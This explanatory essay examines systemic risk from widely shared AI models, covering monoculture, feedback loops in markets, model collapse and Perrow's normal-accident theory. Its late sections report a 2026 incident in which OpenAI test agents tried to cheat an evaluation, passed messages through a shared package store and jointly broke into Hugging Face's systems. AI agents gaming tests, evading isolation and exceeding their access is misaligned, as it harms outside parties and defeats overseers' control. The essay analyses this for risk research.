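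In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question what these correlations mean. If ten models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong together on one question in ten billion. If instead a tenth of the questions are impossible and the rest are easy, all ten will be wrong together on that tenth. Their errors are then perfectly correlated, but only because of the difficulty of the questions. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty in the exam data that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the correlations shrank and some became slightly negative.

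Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models fail a question because they learned the same falsehood, the question simply looks hard. OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when the researchers studied them alone, but the correlation appeared once they added other companies' models. In the larger dataset, made up mostly of open-weight models, they still found clusters that matched the models' developers, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture.

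The unadjusted correlation still matters for systemic risk, because users fail together whether the cause is a hard question or a shared training error. But the right remedy depends on the cause. If a question is hard for every language model, switching to another vendor's model will not help much, but using a person or a different kind of software might.

### Can a better model lead to worse results?

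The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. (It is less clear whether diversity stabilizes ecosystems in general.) Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared model can make decisions worse even without a shock comparable to disease, which the farming analogy does not suggest.

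In the model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool, and each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Suppose only one of three candidates is strong. Each firm's own ranking puts her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When a ranking does not put her first, she is equally likely to be second or third.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates and miss the strong one only when she comes last, which happens 15% of the time. If both use their own rankings, the firm that hires first misses her 40% of the time. In those cases, the other firm chooses independently between the remaining two and misses her 30% of the time, so both firms miss her only 12% of the time, even though each ranking is less accurate than the algorithm.

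Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whether or not its rival does. If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets the strong candidate 42.5% of the time with the algorithm and 40.5% with its own ranking. If the rival does not, the figures are 50.5% and 44%. So both firms adopt the algorithm and do worse than if neither had. Together they would do best if only one used it, when they would miss her 9% of the time. Sharing the algorithm would beat two private rankings only if it put her first more than 76% of the time.

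*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) limits this loss by proving that, in a more general version of the model, firms that choose for themselves always achieve at least half the value of the best arrangement. The proof assumes, roughly, that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without some such condition, there is no limit on the loss. A faulty update or a manipulated model could violate this condition, so the result is reassuring only about normal operation.

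### The same people rejected everywhere

A shared model may also reject the same people wherever they apply. *Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, introduced a measure of this called outcome homogenization. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found the pattern in systems already in use and reported that improving the models mostly did not reduce it.

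Kim and colleagues used real resumes to simulate 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm chose a language model at random and interviewed the model's top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would have been 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%, if each firm had picked applicants at random, and 75% if all the firms had used the same model. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

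In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that the number of people left without a job depends on the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 positions and all are filled, ten people miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, though using different algorithms changes which ten. Kim and colleagues also found, in a simulation of a full job market, that applicants whom a shared model ranked highly benefited because they received several offers and could choose the firm they preferred.

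This reply is strong for jobs but weaker where the number of places is not fixed. If every bank approves any borrower above a certain score, a shared error can deny someone credit everywhere without any other borrower gaining a loan.

### When is a shared model safer?

A shared model also has advantages. Its provider can spread the cost of testing over all its customers, and one correction can reach them all. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm. The provider of a hosted model can often restore an earlier version for everyone at once, whereas withdrawing CrowdStrike's update did not repair the machines that had already crashed.

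Whether this outweighs the shared exposure depends on how harm grows with the number of users affected. Suppose ten models each serve a tenth of all hospitals, and each has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. A single, better-tested model serving all of them might have a 1% chance. On average, faults would affect 5% of hospitals a year with ten models and 1% with one. But about once a century, the single model would fail at every hospital at the same time, which would almost never happen with ten independent models. If patients can go to another hospital when the model at theirs fails, one failure that affects every hospital may be worse than many smaller ones.

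Deliberate attacks strengthen the case against sharing a model. Having more users does not make an accidental fault more likely, but it gives an attacker more to gain from breaking into the model. Nagaraj and Lee show that the shared risk grows with the number of agents if the attacker's reward also grows with that number and the cost of the attack does not.

Users can keep some of the benefits of sharing a model if they switch versions at different times. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages. If the faulty update had first gone to 1% of the machines that crashed, it would have disabled 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. Staged releases work well for crashes because people notice them immediately. But an update that makes a language model's medical advice slightly worse may pass through every stage before anyone notices.

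### When does buying from several vendors help?

Ross and colleagues split the unexplained part of a model's behavior into a part shared by models of the same family, a part caused by conditions that affect every model, and a private part. With a very large number of users spread equally over *K* families, the floor is

*a*/*K* + *e*,

where *a* is the variance of the family part and *e* is the variance of the part caused by shared conditions. For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.2, the floor is 0.7 with one family, 0.45 with two and 0.3 with five. It can never fall below 0.2.

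A second vendor therefore helps against faults specific to the first, such as a bad update or a security hole. It helps less if both vendors' models learned the same mistakes, because they then behave partly like one family. It does not help against anything in *e*, such as an outage of a shared cloud or a false report that both models treat as true.

A second model is a useful backup if it can do the same work and its provider can handle the extra requests. But if a task needs every model to work, adding vendors makes the task less reliable. For example, three independent services that each work 99% of the time will all be working only about 97% of the time.

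Buyers also use a second model to check the first. When the models disagree, a person knows where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models may be making the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared errors. A buyer could do the same before choosing a backup, by running both models on past cases with known answers and counting how often both are wrong.

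## How do agents that react to the same signals create risk of their own?

A faulty update comes from outside the system, and its users' reactions do not help cause the crash, but in other cases reactions cause most of the damage. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) distinguishes exogenous risk, which comes from outside a system as an earthquake does, from endogenous risk, which participants create by reacting to events and to one another.

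Danielsson and Shin's main example is the Millennium Bridge in London. When it opened on June 10, 2000, it swayed so violently under thousands of walkers that some of them clung to the rails. Each step pushes slightly sideways, but the pushes of a crowd walking at random should cancel out. Once the bridge moved, however, everyone on it shifted at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further and made them shift again. In later tests, the bridge moved only slightly more with each extra walker up to 156, but ten more made it sway sharply. Danielsson and Shin thought the walkers had fallen into step. Igor Belykh and colleagues argued in 2021 that the bridge could sway even if they hadn't, because each person's effort to stay upright can add to the motion. Both accounts attribute the swaying to feedback between the bridge and the people on it.

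According to Danielsson and Shin, endogenous risk appears whenever people react to their surroundings and their actions change those surroundings. They compare exogenous risk to roulette, where no bet affects the wheel and a gambler can learn the odds from past spins. Endogenous risk is more like poker, because the outcome depends on what other players do. Treating a market like roulette does little harm in calm times, when traders hold different views and positions, but it fails in a crisis, when a bank most needs to know its risks.

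The investor George Soros made a related claim in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). He called markets reflexive, meaning that traders' beliefs change prices and the new prices change the beliefs. If lenders think land is a safe investment, they lend more against it, buyers bid up its price, and the lenders seem to have been right. Endogenous risk doesn't require beliefs, since a fixed borrowing rule can also produce it. Reflexivity is also harder to test, because almost any price movement fits it unless someone first specifies how strongly beliefs and prices affect each other.

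### How a 1% fall can grow

A bank that keeps its assets at a fixed multiple of its own money has to sell when prices fall. If a hypothetical bank has 100 in assets, 10 of its own money and a multiple of ten, a 1% fall leaves it with 99 in assets and 9 of its own money. It must then sell 9 in assets to get back to its multiple, which now allows only 90, and every bank like it must do the same.

How far the price falls depends on how strongly it responds to these sales. Suppose all banks are identical, and the price drops by another 0.5% when each sells 9. Each bank then sells about 4 more, the price drops by about 0.2%, and the falls keep shrinking until they stop, with the price down 1.9% in total. If the same sales instead lower the price by 1.5%, the second fall is larger than the first and the third is larger still. The falls shrink only when the banks have much less left to sell. By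 the end, the price is down about 11%, and each bank's assets have shrunk from 100 to 27.

In general, a bank whose assets are *L* times its own money responds to a fall of *x*% by selling about (*L* − 1)*x*% of its assets. If the price drops by *k*% when the banks sell 1% of their assets, the next fall is

*k*(*L* − 1)*x*%.

The early falls grow if *k*(*L* − 1) is more than 1, much as a cascade grows when the branching ratio is more than 1. In the worse case above, *k*(*L* − 1) is 1.5. If the banks held assets worth only five times their own money, it would be 0.67 and the falls would shrink from the start.

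The same rule makes banks buy when prices rise. A 1% rise leaves the first bank with 101 in assets and 11 of its own money, so it buys 9 more in assets and helps push the price up further. Whether prices rise or fall, each bank is only keeping to a sensible limit on its own risk.

Portfolio insurance, a common strategy before the stock market crash of October 1987, had a similar effect without requiring debt. It limited an investor's losses by selling shares as they fell and buying them as they rose. Danielsson and Shin cite an estimate that about $100 billion, around 3% of the market's value, followed formal programs of this kind. The market fell by about 10% between the Wednesday and the Friday before the crash. The programs called for about $12 billion of sales, but investors had made only about $4 billion of them by the weekend, so most of the selling was still to come on Monday.

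### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Quantitative funds choose investments with computer models. In 2007, many of them bought some shares and bet against an equal value of others, so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out. During the week of August 6, several of these funds had their largest losses to date, although the market was fairly calm at first.

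Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losing shares and bets against the previous day's winners. Its average daily return dropped from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into strategies of this type. In 2007, a fund would have needed positions worth about nine times its capital to earn what positions worth twice its capital earned in 1998. Khandani and Lo used a ratio of eight to estimate what a typical fund might have gone through in August 2007.

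| Day in August 2007 | Strategy at the 1998 ratio | Strategy with positions of eight times capital | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps because it had lost money on mortgages and its lenders wanted cash. This lowered the price of shares it had owned and raised the price of those it had bet against. Other funds used similar models and held similar shares, so they lost money too. Many then reduced their positions, which caused further losses. By Thursday night the simulated fund had lost over a quarter of its capital. If it had kept all its positions until Friday, it would have ended the week down only 1.72%, but funds that had already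 sold missed much of the recovery. Newspapers reported that some of the most successful funds had lost 5–30% so far that month.

The rebound is good evidence for this explanation, since a lasting change in the companies' value would probably not have reversed in a day. Khandani and Lo still call their account tentative. In a follow-up (Khandani and Lo, 2011), they used simulations to date the main wave of selling to Monday, August 6, between the market's opening and 1 p.m., after a smaller wave on August 1. They also concluded that some firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had temporarily withdrawn money starting on August 8, which would have made prices more sensitive to each sale.

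A comparison with August 1998 suggests that the danger had grown. That month, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered huge losses and lenders' demands for cash forced funds to sell bonds, but the simulated share strategy was hardly affected. By 2007, more funds held similar shares, and they probably borrowed more to buy them.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

In the Flash Crash, trading volume mattered as a signal as well as price. According to the US regulators' official report, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the main share indices were already down over 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% in minutes. They recovered almost as quickly.

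*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's timeline. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. When other buyers became scarce, these traders began selling the contracts to one another. In the regulators' account, they traded over 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Because the program sold in proportion to volume, even trades that brought in no new buyers could make it sell faster.

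By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover. Individual shares and funds took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

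Using records of every E-mini trade, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The relation between the high-frequency traders' holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the three days before. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The high-frequency traders' programs did not have to malfunction to do this, and someone who tested one of them in a normal market might have found nothing wrong with it.

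Researchers still disagree about how aggressively the mutual fund company sold. The data firm Nanex argued that the company's orders all waited for a buyer, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of them took the best price on offer. Prices recovered within minutes, and the financial system kept working for the time being after August 2007. The two episodes are good evidence of feedback between automated traders, but much weaker evidence that such feedback alone can cause a systemic crisis.

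### Why AI may handle everyday risk well and crises badly

Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022) expect AI to do well at managing everyday financial risks such as fraud or losses on a single portfolio. These events happen often, the rules are clear, and people soon notice mistakes. They think preventing a crisis is much harder for AI, partly because it has few past crises to learn from. A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis about one year in 43, and each crisis exposes links that nobody had noticed.

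The 2008 crisis shows that the size of an initial loss is a poor guide to the economic damage that follows. The market for subprime mortgages, which went to riskier borrowers, was worth less than $1.2 trillion. Even if half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered only half the money, the loss would have been under $300 billion. The crash of October 19, 1987 cost about $600 billion in the United States, yet it had almost no effect on the wider economy. The 2008 crisis was so damaging because of how institutions reacted to one another once they discovered how exposed they might be.

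More data would not fully solve the problem either, because people change their behavior when policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique. An AI system that has learned how banks behaved under old rules may therefore mispredict how banks will respond to its decisions. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann add that AI needs a precise objective, and that nobody can write one for "keep the financial system stable".

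This last argument has become somewhat weaker since 2022. Language models can work from loosely worded instructions and explain their decisions, although the explanation may not match how they reached them. The shortage of past crises and the Lucas critique are still problems for any kind of AI. Human regulators face them too, but Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann think people are better at revising their aims when something unexpected happens.

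They also expect AI to amplify booms and busts. Financial firms will tend to adopt the same successful methods of measuring risk, and years of good results will encourage them to take more risk. An unexpected event will then surprise them all in the same way and lead them to sell the same assets. Their example is August 2007, when they say "AI-based" algorithms coordinated on selling. Their account goes further than that of Khandani and Lo, who blamed forced sales of similar portfolios more than any failure of the algorithms.

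*Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of Danielsson's teaching slides (2026), also describes how a crisis begins. Each bank has to decide whether to stay or to run, which means selling assets and withdrawing funding. On perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 it aims for profit, but on the remaining day it cares most about survival. If others are about to run, the first to sell gets the best price. When the investment firm Archegos failed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

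Suppose running from a false alarm costs a bank 1 unit and staying in a real crisis costs it 20 units. The bank should then run once it thinks the chance of a crisis is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Banks with different models might put the chance anywhere from 2% to 8%, so only some of them would run. If they all use the same model and its estimate rises from 4% to 6%, they all run, and they may cause the crisis they were trying to escape.

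Danielsson argues that AI systems could coordinate in this way without exchanging messages. One system withdraws funding, prices move, and the others treat the movement as information. They could also coordinate on staying and absorb the shock together. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann cite an experiment in which learning algorithms kept prices above competitive levels, which is some evidence that algorithms can coordinate through prices alone. They add that an owner need only tell such an algorithm to maximize profit.

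Danielsson's other main concern is speed. He expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Official help arrives at human speed, so an AI system that predicts it will come too late has more reason to run. He says the departments that manage banks' cash are already among the largest users of AI in banking. But the slides contain no measurements of how their systems would behave under stress, so the claim that AI makes runs more likely remains a prediction.

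### Do language models herd less than people?

The experiment by Hansen and Lee at the Federal Reserve seems to be evidence against this risk, since language models followed their private information more often than finance professionals did. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Thomas Henning and colleagues found a similar result in a laboratory market where human traders often create bubbles. The language models mostly kept the price near the asset's known value, but their strategies varied less than people's. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira gave language-model traders different strategies to follow and found that bubbles could form.

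These results are less reassuring than they look, because traders can all move together without herding. Suppose 100 traders each get an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, and each trades on it. About 70 of them will usually be right. If all 100 get the same signal, they are all right 70% of the time and all wrong the other 30%, even though none of them copies another. Hansen and Lee's participants had private signals, but banks that use the same model and news service may not.

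The simulated market of Ross and colleagues, in which false commentary misled every model at once, is closer to that situation. Danielsson's prediction also concerns traders who fear bankruptcy. Researchers could test it by having language models trade with borrowed money and a limit on losses, in a market where their trades move the price, and comparing them with people under the same conditions.

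### Predictions that change what they predict

The same kind of feedback exists outside markets. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be quick, drivers take it and slow it down. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *Performative Prediction* in a 2020 paper. When the operator keeps retraining a model on outcomes that its predictions have influenced, a simple version of the feedback is

*p*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *a* + *bp*<sub>*t*</sub>.

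Here *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the prediction in round *t*, *a* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the prediction, and *b* is how much the outcome changes when the prediction rises by one. The predictions settle at *a*/(1 − *b*) if *b* is between −1 and 1, because each round then brings them closer to that value.

For a hypothetical road with *a* = 30 and *b* = −0.5, a first forecast of 10 minutes attracts enough drivers to make the journey take 25. The next forecasts are 25, 17.5 and 21.25, and they eventually settle at 20. If drivers respond more strongly, with *a* = 50 and *b* = −1.5, a forecast of 20 would still be correct. But a forecast of 18 leads to 23, then 15.5, then 26.75, and the swings keep growing until something limits them, such as the number of drivers.

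Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general result. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the model changes, β how much the slope of the training objective changes when the data or the model changes, and γ how strongly the objective curves around its minimum. Repeated retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β, which means that people don't react too strongly to the predictions. The proof requires an objective with a single minimum, which large neural networks generally lack, so it doesn't guarantee that retraining them will converge.

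Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges her more interest. The higher payments make default more likely, and if she defaults, the prediction seems confirmed. The model can be stable and accurate even though a lower rate would have led to fewer defaults.

### Models that learn from other models

As AI systems write more of the text online, developers risk training new models on the output of old ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), where each model learned from its predecessor's output. The models' output first began to lose rare cases and later became much worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models need not collapse if developers keep the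 original data and add generated data to it.

The simplest case is a model that only has to learn an average. Suppose the first model uses 100 real observations with a variance of 1, so its estimate has an error variance of 0.01. The second uses 100 observations generated by the first, inherits its error and adds another 0.01. After 100 generations the error variance is 1, as large as the variance of the original data. If each model instead trains on all the data produced so far, the new error in generation *k* has only 1/*k* of the weight. The error variance is then

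0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds 0.0165.

Fresh data also helps. If 10% of each new batch is real and the rest comes from the previous model, 90% of the old error carries over each time. The feedback equation then applies with *b* = 0.9, and the error variance levels off at about 0.05. Developers can also keep older data and filter out what looks generated, so a complete collapse seems unlikely. The more plausible danger is that models lose rare facts and spread common mistakes, since filters may miss both problems.

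### What takes the place of a price?

Endogenous risk can arise without a market only if many agents both react to and change the same thing, such as the traffic on a road, the text on the web, a shared code repository or the response time of an AI service. An overloaded service is a clear example because programs often resend failed requests, which adds to the load.

A hypothetical service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 90. It stops for one second, and all 90 requests fail. If users' programs resend each failed request once, the service receives 180 requests in the next second and 80 fail. The backlog then shrinks by 10 every second until it is gone. If the programs instead resend each failed request twice, the service receives 270 requests in the next second, of which 170 fail, and it receives 430 the second after that. The overload keeps growing even though the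 original fault lasted only a second. Programs can prevent this by waiting longer after each failure before resending.

Errors in these signals may last longer than errors in prices, because correcting them is usually unprofitable. When forced sales make a share too cheap, someone can profit by buying it, which may partly explain why prices recovered on August 10, 2007. A person who corrects a false claim on the web seldom earns anything from it.

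The idea of endogenous risk adds little when agents' actions don't affect what they observe. If every hospital uses the same model to read X-rays, the model may make the same mistake thousands of times, but a wrong diagnosis doesn't change the next patient's X-ray. The risk here is common exposure, and it would become partly endogenous if the developer retrained the model on medical records that included the model's earlier diagnoses.

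## Do tight coupling and emergent behaviour make accidents unavoidable?

When programs keep resending failed requests, a one-second fault can become a lasting overload even though every program works as its designers intended. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are bound to fail like this occasionally. He thought engineers could not prevent such failures by adding warnings and safeguards, because these complicate the system and may create new kinds of accident.

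Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As he recounts in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed there at once. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted, and all of it might have if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

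Perrow called this a "normal" accident because he thought it followed from the structure of the plant, even if it happened rarely. He blamed two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, for example because one component serves several parts of the plant. If a plant has 100 parts that can fail, there are 4,950 possible pairs of failures and about 3.9 million possible sets of four, far too many to test. The second is tight coupling, which means that steps cannot be delayed or reordered and there is little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

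| | Simple, linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. The failure of a dam is very hard to stop because the system is tightly coupled, but it is easy to understand.

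Perrow also thought the two properties call for opposite kinds of organization. Tight coupling requires central control, since there is only time for a fast, planned response by people who can see the whole system. But complexity requires local control, because only the operators closest to a strange combination of faults can make sense of it. He doubted that an organization could have both, and concluded that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign some of the most dangerous technologies.

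However, calling an accident "unavoidable" means little without a rate. A plant with a 1% chance of such an accident each year has a 63% chance of at least one in a century, but if the yearly chance is 0.01%, the chance over a century is only 1%. Perrow's theory doesn't provide these rates. He also says it doesn't explain several of the most famous disasters since 1984. He attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes.

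### Can a well-run organization avoid normal accidents?

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which seemed to run dangerous operations with very few accidents. Their examples included two aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes the traits these researchers thought such organizations share. Leaders and staff agree that safety matters as much as performance, and the organizations learn from near misses and have plenty of backups. They also have a strong common culture, which was Weick's answer to Perrow's dilemma. If everyone learns the same principles, people on the spot can decide much as their superiors would.

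Dulac and colleagues object that these organizations were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send planes elsewhere. The researchers also described staff who knew almost everything technical about their work, which is hard to reconcile with interactive complexity. If this objection is right, the good safety records support Perrow's theory, or at least don't contradict it.

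Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was adding backups and protective devices. They accept that these can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that had been added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also use less dangerous materials, remove unnecessary complexity or loosen the coupling. Engineers can even limit the damage from an accident without predicting its cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

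Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. In one near miss, during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, the signal for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. Someone had to drive out and signal them to stop.

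According to Perrow, Sagan found the high-reliability view inadequate and gave further reasons to expect accidents. People in these organizations could not take in everything they needed to know, and groups protected their own interests, so the organizations often failed to learn from accidents. However, Perrow is not a neutral judge. Also, none of these near misses caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so a defender of the high-reliability view can count them as successes.

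To test Perrow's theory against the high-reliability view, researchers would have to rate systems for complexity and coupling before they knew which ones had accidents. Otherwise, they may call a system tightly coupled because it failed. They would then need accident rates per unit of activity, such as per million landings, as Dulac and colleagues recommend. If better training and management greatly reduced accidents without changes to the plants' design, that would support the high-reliability view. If the rate hardly changed until engineers loosened the coupling, that would support Perrow. Investigators would also have to study plants that had the same weaknesses but no accident, which Perrow says they rarely do.

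### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, the broker Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight had stopped using one of its trading functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The function relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter and did not retest the old function. In late July 2012, it installed new code that reused the signal for switching on the old function. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. On that server, the signal switched on the old function, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

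At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's computers began sending staff automatic e-mails that identified the error. Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market for customers whose orders it had already filled. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account also collected trades from other sources.

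The engineers looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. One attempted fix was to remove the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old function there too. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and by then the system had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%. The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), though the market as a whole kept working.

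The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion in bets against other shares. At that average pace, Knight would have passed the limit in about one second, which is too fast for a supervisor to react but slow enough for a program.

This is strong evidence that tight coupling makes an error more damaging, but weaker evidence that the error was unavoidable. Much as at Three Mile Island, several faults combined after being harmless for years, and a repair made things worse. But the SEC concluded that a simple check by a second person could have prevented the episode.

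### What is emergent about a group of agents?

In Perrow's accidents something usually breaks, but a system can also misbehave when every part works. Darius and colleagues call a system's behavior emergent if it arises from the interaction of the parts and nobody can deduce or explain it from the parts' own behavior. This definition is hard to test because somebody may find an explanation later. A more practical definition is behavior that the whole system shows but no part shows when tested alone. For example, a heater set to keep a room above 22°C and an air conditioner set to keep it below 20°C both pass their own tests, but in the same room they work against each other all day.

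In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the AI evaluation organization METR and from Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant each to work in isolation. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be hacked in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for others in an internal store of software packages that all the agents used.

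About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents believed that an automated checker would read the record of their work and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the belief spread from one agent to the next without weakening.

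Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved some things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would likely ruin their own chances on the test but give the others information. One agent handed out roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this division of labor.

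Such a test could still have revealed the willingness to cheat. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that had tried to get around its restrictions in May, before the message board existed. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The organized effort was therefore emergent in the practical sense, but many of the tendencies behind it were not. It is also uncertain how effective the effort was. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes, and they warn that these may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. Running the same agents with and without a message board would be a better test.

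### Was the Hugging Face incident a normal accident?

The incident fits the complexity half of Perrow's theory well. The package store was a shared component that connected agents OpenAI believed to be separate. It was also partly a safeguard, since agents were supposed to get software from it instead of the public internet, but it became their main way out. In that respect it resembles the piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor.

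Tight coupling explains less, because people had weeks to respond, although events moved much faster once the attack was under way. By OpenAI's account, an internal team had seen agents using a message board by late May. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to the hacking test and decided they did not need to stop the test. The agents' activity made the store crash on July 4. OpenAI replaced the store and restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20. OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

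Perrow's theory also doesn't account for AI agents that can search for a combination of faults that works. His accidents are rare because several faults have to coincide by chance. A weakness that might never matter by accident can become dangerous when thousands of agents are looking for it. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, there would be an 83% chance of at least one success in 17,600 attempts.

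### Which uses of AI are tightly coupled?

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in a 2018 paper, *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"*. He argued that even narrow AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are often opaque, closely linked to other systems and used in competitive settings. The point about opacity seems right for language models, since nobody can list in advance all the ways they might respond to one another. Whether they are tightly coupled depends on how people use them.

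According to the summary of *Normal Accidents* on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website, many health care organizations are complex but only hospitals would count as tightly coupled. The same distinction applies to AI. A model that drafts letters for an employee to read is loosely coupled, because the letter can wait and the employee can write it herself. If the same model can send payments or change live software without approval, it is much more tightly coupled. The trading programs in the Flash Crash were an extreme case. The number of firms using AI is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A survey would need to measure how long staff have to stop an action and whether they can undo it.

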